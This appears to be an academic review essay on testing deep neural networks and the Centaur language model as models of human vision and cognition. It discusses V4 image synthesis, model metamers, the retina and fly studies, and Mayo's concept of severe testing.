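Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, accept most of the criticism and say that the problem is getting worse. In their online game ClickMe, players highlighted the parts of an image that help identify the object. People chose the faces of animals and the wheels and headlights of cars, whereas a vision transformer relied on the grass around a hare. Above a certain level of accuracy, the regions important to a network matched people's choices less as its accuracy increased. Linsley and Serre blame the training data and the goals networks are trained to achieve, rather than networks as such. They propose training on data closer to an animal's experience, such as realistic three-dimensional scenes that change over time.

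The evidence for this growing gap has a weakness because it relies on feature attribution to find a network's important regions. Clark and colleagues showed that such methods can give nearly the same scores to networks that rely on a watermark and networks that do not. Better evidence comes from training networks to match the human maps. Linsley and colleagues report that these networks also predicted IT better and became more human-like in their sensitivity to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network mislabel it.

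In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues reply that they never proposed abandoning deep networks, but they reject the idea that a model of vision must be able to process photographs. JIM, a network from 1992, recognises only simple line drawings, but unlike standard deep networks, it accounts for people's sensitivity to how the parts of an object fit together. Brain-Score could not usefully score such a model.

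Whether better models exist therefore depends on the phenomenon. No other kind of model recognises objects in photographs nearly as well as deep networks do, so DiCarlo and colleagues are right about that ability. But JIM better explains people's sensitivity to the relations between parts. *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* compared deep networks with hand-designed models that also accept photographs, and found that some of the hand-designed models matched human brain scans of V1 more closely.

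### Images designed to drive chosen neurons

Golan and colleagues point out that a model that accepts any image allows much harder tests than predicting responses to more photographs. Researchers can use the model to design new images and show them to an animal or a person.

In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a deep network to design images that would activate chosen sites in area V4 of monkeys' visual cortex. They first fitted a map from the network to the recording sites, using ordinary images. Then they started from random pixels and repeatedly adjusted them to raise the model's predicted response at one site. When the monkeys saw the resulting images, which looked like abstract patterns, the chosen sites fired on average about 40% more than they had for the most effective natural image. They also tried to activate one site while keeping its neighbours quiet. This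 worked less completely, but often well enough to control sites that responded to overlapping parts of the image.

This is much stronger evidence than a Brain-Score. If a network relied on a feature that only accompanies the one driving the neuron, it would tend to produce images full of the wrong feature, and the neuron would not respond strongly. The network must therefore capture roughly what makes these sites fire, even for images unlike any used to fit the map.

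But the researchers intervened only on the image. Their experiment shows that the network approximates how V4 activity depends on the image, not that V4 computes its response through the same steps.

### Images that only the network finds alike

Designed images can also reveal what a network ignores. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical to people because they have the same effect on each of the eye's three types of colour receptor. Vision scientists call such lights metamers. Jenelle Feather and colleagues created metamers for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023).

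They gave a network a natural image and recorded the activity in one layer. Then they started from noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity in that layer, which made it a metamer of the original image. For example, if a layer had a single unit that added two pixels, the pixel values 3 and 1 would be a metamer of 0 and 4. All later layers depend only on this layer, so the network gives both images the same label. If the network ignored the same differences between images as people do, people should also see the same kind of object in both.

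People could usually recognise metamers from early layers, but those from late layers were often completely unrecognisable and looked like noise. Feather and colleagues found this in networks for vision and for hearing, whether or not the networks had learned from labelled examples. Training networks to resist adversarial attacks made the metamers easier to recognise but did not make them fully recognisable.

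Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, largely the same ones that people found hard. So the task does not require a network to ignore these differences, and each network ignores some that others do not. Scores on standard brain benchmarks did not predict how recognisable a network's metamers were. This makes sense because two natural photographs almost never differ only in ways that a network ignores.

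The metamer results are compatible with the V4 experiment because the two studies tested different things. Bashivan and colleagues looked for image changes that strongly affect a neuron in V4, a middle area of the visual system. Feather and colleagues looked for changes that do not affect a network, and found the largest discrepancies in late layers. A network can correctly predict what excites a neuron while failing to predict which images a person would treat as the same.

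### Running a network on brain activity

*Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* (2022) reported the mismatch between the order of layers and the order of brain areas. Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love tested whether a network could use the parts of brain activity that resemble its own. Activity in a brain area and a layer may be correlated for reasons unrelated to recognising objects, such as the brightness of the image.

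Sexton and Love fitted a map from the activity of a brain area to the activity of a layer in a deep network. For a new image, they replaced the layer's own activity with the translated brain activity, let the later layers run as usual, and checked whether the network still identified the object. In three datasets, the network identified objects best when the brain activity was put into late layers, and this was true for every area along the ventral stream.

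Sexton and Love conclude that even early visual areas carry information about the category of an object. The timing of the activity suggests that later areas send this information back to the early ones. A feedforward network has no connections from later layers to earlier ones.

Errors in the translated activity pass through more steps if they enter at an early layer, so part of the result may arise only because late layers tolerate a poor translation better. The experiment also intervenes on the network and not on the brain, so the brain may not use the category information that can be decoded from its early areas.

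### Which features to attribute to the cortex

The evidence that the ventral stream is hierarchical comes mainly from anatomy and the timing of responses. Networks might add a correspondence between particular layers and particular areas, which 3M++ also requires. Gokce and Schrimpf found some support for a rough ordering. Training improved the match to IT most and the match to V1 least, as one would expect if later areas respond to more complex features. But Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam, using a more powerful design for brain scans, found a close match only between V1 and early layers. This finding and Sexton and Love's results are enough reason not to treat a network's fourth layer, for example, as a model of V4 just because it predicts V4 best.

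The case for shared representations is stronger, but only partial. Trained networks predict IT better than untrained ones, and the images designed for V4 show that some of the match holds well beyond natural photographs. The middle of the ventral stream therefore probably responds to features much like those in trained networks. The metamers and the reverse predictions are good evidence that this is not true of everything a network represents, particularly in its late layers. None of these experiments shows that the brain uses the shared features as the network does. Showing that would require disturbing the neurons that carry them.

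None of this supports the claim that the cortex learns by the same rule as the networks. Nearly all these networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Brain-Score measures networks only after training, and many procedures could produce similar weights. The scores also do not identify the task a network was trained on. Gokce and Schrimpf found that networks trained without labels reached the same plateau as networks trained to name objects. Training may hardly affect the match with V1, since untrained convolutional networks do as well there as those trained by backpropagation, according to the title of a 2026 paper by Nils Leutengger. To find out how the cortex learns, researchers would need to record how its responses change while an animal is learning and compare those changes with the predictions of each rule.

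## How can an explanation found in a model be tested on the organism?

When researchers find a mechanism in a network, Hu and colleagues recommend testing its predictions about the animal independently of the analysis used to find the mechanism and, where possible, independently of the network. But some tests are so easy that passing them means little. A pupil who has memorised the answers to ten sums will do well on a test of those sums even if they can't add.

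The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo has turned this idea into a requirement, which she applies to neural networks in her blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*. Under her weak severity requirement, data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method could hardly have exposed the claim as false even if it were false. A severe test is one that a false claim would probably fail.

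Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who criticise deep networks as models of vision, adopted the requirement in a 2023 paper, *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*. They want to test the claim that a network categorises images using the same features or mechanisms as people. They argue that many celebrated similarities between networks and people don't meet even the weak requirement, because the studies would not have revealed a difference in mechanism if there were one. Showing that one network predicts the data better than another doesn't meet it either, since both could be using the wrong features.

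### Swapping the parts of an object

Mayo describes an experiment that meets the requirement. People and networks learned to sort objects into categories from labelled examples, without being told the rule. The rule depended on how an object's parts were arranged, but during training the parts alone were enough to identify the category.

Suppose every object in one category has a disc above a bar, and every object in the other has a cone above a cube. A person who has noticed the arrangement will sort them all correctly, and so will a network that only detects discs. More objects of the same two kinds can't reveal the difference, but an object with the bar above the disc can, because it has the parts of the first category without their arrangement.

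When the researchers swapped the relations between the parts, people changed their answers but the network did not. The network had apparently learned which parts went with which label, while people had learned how the parts were related.

Bowers and colleagues say that reviewers often dismiss such findings as "negative results" and ask for a model that behaves like people instead. Mayo suggests calling them "falsifying results". A null result in statistics usually means only that a study failed to find an effect, whereas this experiment found a difference that the claim of similarity rules out. Mayo adds that modifying the network until its answers match people's would not restore the claim. The modified network could also be getting those answers in a different way, so it would need a new test.

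### Centaur

The dispute about severity has since moved from vision to a model of human behaviour in general. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. A typical transcript describes two slot machines, then lists which one the participant chose each time and how many points it gave. The researchers trained Centaur to predict only the participants' choices. They kept Llama's 70 billion parameters fixed and trained about 105 million additional ones (0.15% as many).

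Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants in each experiment to test the model. They scored each choice as −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the option the person chose, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.56 for cognitive models designed for particular tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56%. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. Bowers and colleagues give this as 159 out of 160, although Binz and colleagues had not built a cognitive model for every experiment.

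Centaur also did well on some experiments that were not in its training data. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets. Another used three slot machines, whereas the slot-machine experiments in the training data used either two or more than three.

Testing Centaur on new participants guards against it memorising individuals, but hardly tests whether it makes choices the way people do. The new participants did the same experiments as the old ones, so any regularity in the transcripts that helps to predict one group will also help to predict the other.

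Binz and colleagues also ran a more demanding test. In an earlier experiment, people could predict the moves of human players in simple economic games but struggled to predict those of an artificial agent with matched statistics. Centaur showed the same pattern, with an accuracy of 64% for human players and 35% for the artificial agent. A model that was simply good at finding patterns might have predicted both equally well, so Centaur could have failed this test.

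### 256 digits and one millisecond

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely. They altered the experiments and looked at how Centaur's behaviour changed. In a digit-span task, people can repeat about seven digits after a single presentation, while Centaur could often recall 256. In a reaction-time task, it responded accurately in whatever time the researchers requested, even one millisecond.

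The memory result is the more damaging of the two because digit span was one of the tasks on which Centaur had predicted people's responses better than a cognitive model. If the lists in the original experiments stayed close to the length that people can manage, a model with no human-like limit could predict those responses well. Longer lists reveal that Centaur lacks this limit, probably because the digits are still in the text it receives and a language model can copy from text thousands of words long.

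The reaction times are weaker evidence. The one-millisecond figures are numbers Centaur wrote because the instructions asked for them, not measurements of how long it took to respond. Binz and colleagues instead predicted reaction times from how uncertain Centaur was about each choice, since people tend to respond more slowly when more answers are plausible. This uncertainty accounted for more of the variation than the cognitive models did. The one-millisecond responses don't refute those predictions, but they show that Centaur will follow an instruction that no person could, which matters if researchers want to use it in place of participants.

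Bowers and colleagues also argue that even if Centaur had behaved like a person in these tests, it would be unclear what that showed about the mind. Binz partly agrees. When The New York Times (2025) asked whether the system pointed to a new theory of the mind, he replied that it "doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box". The Centaur paper describes translating the model into a theory as the next step.

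In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) doubt that a model like Centaur can lead to a theory of cognition. A theory of cognition rules some things out. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to recall an event more easily the longer ago it happened. A language model trained on data with either pattern would learn it, so the success of this kind of training is not evidence for any particular account of memory. This is a good objection to the method but a weaker one to Centaur itself, because the trained model makes definite predictions, and Bowers and colleagues found some that were wrong.

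### Letting the model play by itself

A model that predicts each choice from a person's previous choices can be accurate largely because it is given those choices. Suppose someone chooses slot machine A for the first 55 trials, notices that it has stopped paying, and chooses B for the remaining 45. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule is applied to its own previous choices instead of the person's, starting from A, it chooses A on every trial.

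Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, therefore gave Centaur its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In a game of this kind, the better machine changed after 50 trials. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs never, although it had been better than the original Llama at predicting choices one at a time. This part of the study shows that a model can predict choices well but simulate them poorly. It is weaker evidence of how far Centaur is from human behaviour, because the choices Centaur had predicted came from a simple learning model, not from people.

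The other two tasks used human data. One was a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data. Centaur made many more errors than people, and a model designed for the task predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. The other was the horizon task, in which people choose between two machines either once or six times. With six choices ahead, they are more willing to try the machine they know less about, because they can use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found no such effect in Centaur.

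Binz and colleagues had run their own simulation of the horizon task and reached a different conclusion. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and its choices seemed to give about as much weight as people's did to information about the less familiar machine. The averages don't conflict with Namazova and colleagues' finding, since two players can earn the same number of points while exploring at different times. The disagreement about exploration is harder to explain. The two groups used different measures, and Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with only 31 people, so it is hard to say who is right without running both analyses on the same simulations.

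### Removing the question

Researchers can also test Centaur by removing information that a person would need. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, suggested that it may rely on patterns in the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time, and on two of the four when they deleted everything except the earlier choices.

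However, Centaur's predictions were worse in every condition than with the original text, so it had been using some of what Liu and Ding removed. Ignoring the instruction to answer "J" is also not clearly a failure, because the transcript showed the participant pressing other keys and Centaur had been trained to predict the participant's choices.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, extended the test to 27 experiments, using eight smaller models that they had trained on the same data as Centaur. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

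R = (ln k − score with text removed) / (ln k − score with full text)

Here k is the number of possible answers, and ln k is the score for guessing. With two answers, guessing scores 0.69. If a model scores 0.49 with the full text and 0.59 without the instructions, R is 0.10/0.20, or a half.

| What the models received | Average R |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with vague phrases in place of stimuli and outcomes | −0.12 |
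| Minimal instructions and earlier choices only | −0.26 |

The vague phrases kept the layout of each trial but removed its content, for example by replacing a number of points with "some points". The models then lost their advantage, so Oh and Gobet conclude that neither the earlier choices nor the layout can explain that advantage.

The negative values are a reason for some caution about the size of the effect. A model that lacks information can guess, which gives an R of zero. It does worse only if it makes confident wrong predictions, perhaps because the altered text is unlike anything in its training data, so some of the loss may come from the strangeness of the text. The results still make a pure shortcut unlikely for most of the experiments, though this conclusion applies to the smaller models and not to Centaur itself.

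These studies agree more than their titles suggest. The models do use what participants saw and were told, but they may process that information differently from people. Oh and Gobet, who don't regard their models as theories of cognition, propose using them to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, so that psychologists can see where their own theories fall short.

Binz and colleagues give an example in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break ties. This rule fitted people's choices better than older theories but worse than Centaur. Among the choices that only Centaur predicted, the researchers found that people sometimes preferred a product with fewer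 positive ratings if a more reliable expert liked it. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which fitted as well as Centaur. This explanation is understandable and falsifiable, but the researchers arrived at it by examining the choices it had to fit, so a new experiment would test it more severely.

### From a model retina to real interneurons

Retina researchers have compared the inside of a network fitted to the retina's output with real cells. Ganglion cells send that output to the brain. Several kinds of interneuron, including bipolar and amacrine cells, lie between the light-sensitive cells and the ganglion cells.

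In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer network to predict how a salamander's ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. Its predictions were almost as accurate as the variability of the cells allows. The researchers then tested it with the artificial stimuli that physiologists have used for decades, and it reproduced many known effects even though it had been fitted only to natural scenes.

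One of these is the omitted stimulus response. If a light flashes regularly and then stops, some ganglion cells fire at about the time the next flash was due. The longer the interval between flashes, the later they fire.

Hidenori Tanaka and colleagues (2019), whose team overlapped with Maheswaranathan's, had worked out how to reduce such a network to a small circuit for each effect. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, they divide a ganglion cell's response among the units of the first layer. Let α go from 0 to 1 as the stimulus fades in from a blank screen, let hᵢ be the activity of unit i, and let r be the ganglion cell's response. The contribution of unit i is

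Aᵢ = ∫ (∂r/∂hᵢ) (dhᵢ/dα) dα

and the contributions add up to the total change in r. For example, if r = h₁ − h₂ and the two units reach activities of 6 and 2, their contributions are 6 and −2, and the response is 4. The first layer contains only a few types of unit, each repeated across the image, so the researchers added up the contributions of each type and kept the types that mattered most.

This is a form of integrated gradients, which gives suppressors high scores. That is acceptable here because a unit that subtracts something is part of how the network produces its response. For most of the effects, the reduced circuits agreed with mechanisms that physiologists had already proposed. For the omitted stimulus response, they led to a new hypothesis, that the delay depends on how the circuit combines units with different timing.

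Checking whether the network reproduced known effects was a stricter test than checking its predictions for more natural scenes, since a network could easily have learned to predict responses to natural scenes without behaving like a retina when a light stops flashing. But many different circuits might pass this test, because it still concerns only the output.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore also compared the network's inner units with interneurons that they had recorded separately and not used to fit the network. The interneurons' responses were highly correlated with those of units in the network. The comparison could have failed even if the network had predicted the ganglion cells' responses perfectly. But with thousands of units to choose from, a network with the wrong mechanism might contain equally good matches, and the more often that would happen, the weaker the test is.

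A match between responses also doesn't establish that the cell and the unit have the same causal role. To test the causal roles proposed in the new account of the omitted stimulus response, a physiologist could silence one of the interneuron types in the circuit and check whether the response to the missing flash shifts in time or disappears as the reduced circuit predicts.

### Silencing a cell type in the fly and in the network

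Benjamin Cowley and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, made the silencing of neurons part of their model's training. A courting male fruit fly follows the female and sings by vibrating a wing, and both behaviours depend on what he sees. Visual information passes from the visual system to the central brain through a few dozen types of visual projection neuron. The researchers silenced more than a dozen of these types, one at a time in different flies, and recorded how courtship changed.

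The researchers' network received a reconstruction of what the male fly saw and predicted his movements and song. All the visual information had to pass through a narrow layer with one unit for each cell type. In what they call knockout training, the researchers set a unit to zero whenever the training data came from flies with the matching cell type silenced.

Suppose that two cell types contribute 5 and 2 to a male fly's speed, for a total of 7. A network trained only on normal flies could match this with units that contribute 6 and 1, or any other pair that adds up to 7. If the network is also trained on flies with the first type silenced, whose speed is 2, its second unit must contribute 2 on its own, which leaves 5 for the first. Training on knockouts therefore rules out some of the networks that produce the same output in different ways. It doesn't rule out all of them, because later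 layers could compensate if a unit's activity were, for example, twice as large.

The network was trained on the silencing experiments, so predicting more behaviour from the same kinds of silenced fly shows only that it has learned the effects of those interventions, not that it can predict the effects of new ones. Recordings from some of the real neurons provided a better test. The network had been trained only on behaviour, yet its units predicted how the matching cell types responded to visual stimuli. Each unit was assigned to a cell type in advance, so the researchers could not search for the best match afterwards.

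Earlier work had suggested that each cell type detects one visual feature and drives one behaviour. In Cowley and colleagues' network, combinations of cell types drive each part of courtship, including types that biologists had associated with other behaviours. Silencing two types together would test this conclusion well, because the network makes a definite prediction for every pair, and the effects of silencing each type alone do not determine the effect of silencing both. Compensation could complicate the result, because genetic silencing lasts much longer than a dose of a drug, and the songbird experiments showed how much a circuit can adjust in a few days.

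| Test | What could have failed | What could be wrong even if the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur predicts new participants | The prediction of choices in familiar experiments | Almost anything about how people choose |
| Centaur recalls longer lists | A human-like limit on memory (it did fail) | The cause of the limit |
| Retina network responds to artificial stimuli | The step from natural scenes to other images | The cells inside the circuit |
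| Retina units match interneurons | The responses of cells not used in fitting | What those cells contribute to the output |
| Fly units match recorded neurons | The pairing of each unit with a cell type | How the cell types act together |

The fly study comes closest to testing causal roles, because it used the results of silencing cells to match each model unit to a cell type. The retina study's explanation, a small circuit for each effect, is easier to state. Unlike Li and colleagues' study of the mouse's two hemispheres, neither study includes interventions chosen because rival explanations predicted different results.

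### Can anyone measure severity?

Severity can be calculated for a simple statistical claim. Suppose that silencing a brain area reduces licking by 9 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points and normally distributed errors. If the true reduction were only 5 points, the experiment would give a result below 9 about 98% of the time. The claim that the reduction is more than 5 points has therefore passed a test with a severity of 0.98. For the claim that it is more than 8 points, the severity is 0.69. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) notes that severity is related to the power of a test but differs from it. Unlike power, which is a property of the planned test, severity also depends on the result.

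The same paper points out that such calculations generally rely on assumptions about the data. The difficulty is greater for a claim about a mechanism, because estimating how likely a false explanation would have been to fail requires knowing which false explanations are possible and how each would behave. Nobody knows this for the visual cortex. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that many questions arise about what severity requires in practice.

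Some tests are still more severe than others, even if this objection rules out precise numbers. Researchers can build deliberately wrong models and see whether the test rejects them. For instance, simulated optogenetic stimulation ruled out networks that ordinary recordings had supported. Passing a test is weak evidence if most of the wrong models pass it too. A test that rejects them all is severe with respect to those models, though a critic can still propose another.

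The weak requirement can also be applied without calculating a probability. For example, more pictures of discs above bars clearly could not have revealed that a network only detects discs.

### A model's intended range

Bowers and colleagues submitted their tests of Centaur to *Nature*, which had published the model. The journal declined the submission, and Bowers quotes the editor's reasons in a comment under Mayo's post. The editor said that Centaur's authors had acknowledged it is not a theory, and that nobody should expect it to behave like people "in extreme situations". Bowers replies that it is not extreme to expect a model of human memory to have a limited memory.

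The editor's principle is sound, since the law of springs is still a good law even though it fails once a spring breaks. But that law comes with a limit, whereas Binz and colleagues write in their abstract that Centaur can simulate what people do in "any experiment expressible in natural language". Recalling a long list of digits is such an experiment. Exempting absurd instructions from the claim, such as a request to respond in one millisecond, would be fair, but exempting a longer version of a task in the training data is harder to justify.

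A limit missing from the model can also matter in ordinary situations, such as reading a sentence. Oh and Linzen (2026) point out that as language models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse at explaining how people read. They attribute this partly to the models' superhuman memory for their training data and for the text they have just received.

Another journal, *eLife*, objected that the criticism depended on one result that different training might change. A later model might recall only seven digits, which would be a reason to test that model but wouldn't change what the published one does. If its developers had trained the later model specifically to stop at seven, the digit-span task would no longer be a severe test, and they would need to look for other signs of human memory, such as whether the model forgets the same digits first as people do.

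The best evidence about the range of these models comes from experiments unlike those in their training data. Oh and Gobet tested their 14 models on 18 new experiments from Psych-201, a larger collection that Centaur's developers introduced with *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). On familiar experiments, all 14 had beaten the best language model without the extra training, but only three did so on the new ones. Oh and Gobet therefore trust their models' estimates only for the kinds of experiment the models were trained on. If the model's range were limited in this way, 256 digits might fall outside it and no longer count against the model. But then its success with seven digits would not be evidence about why people stop at seven.
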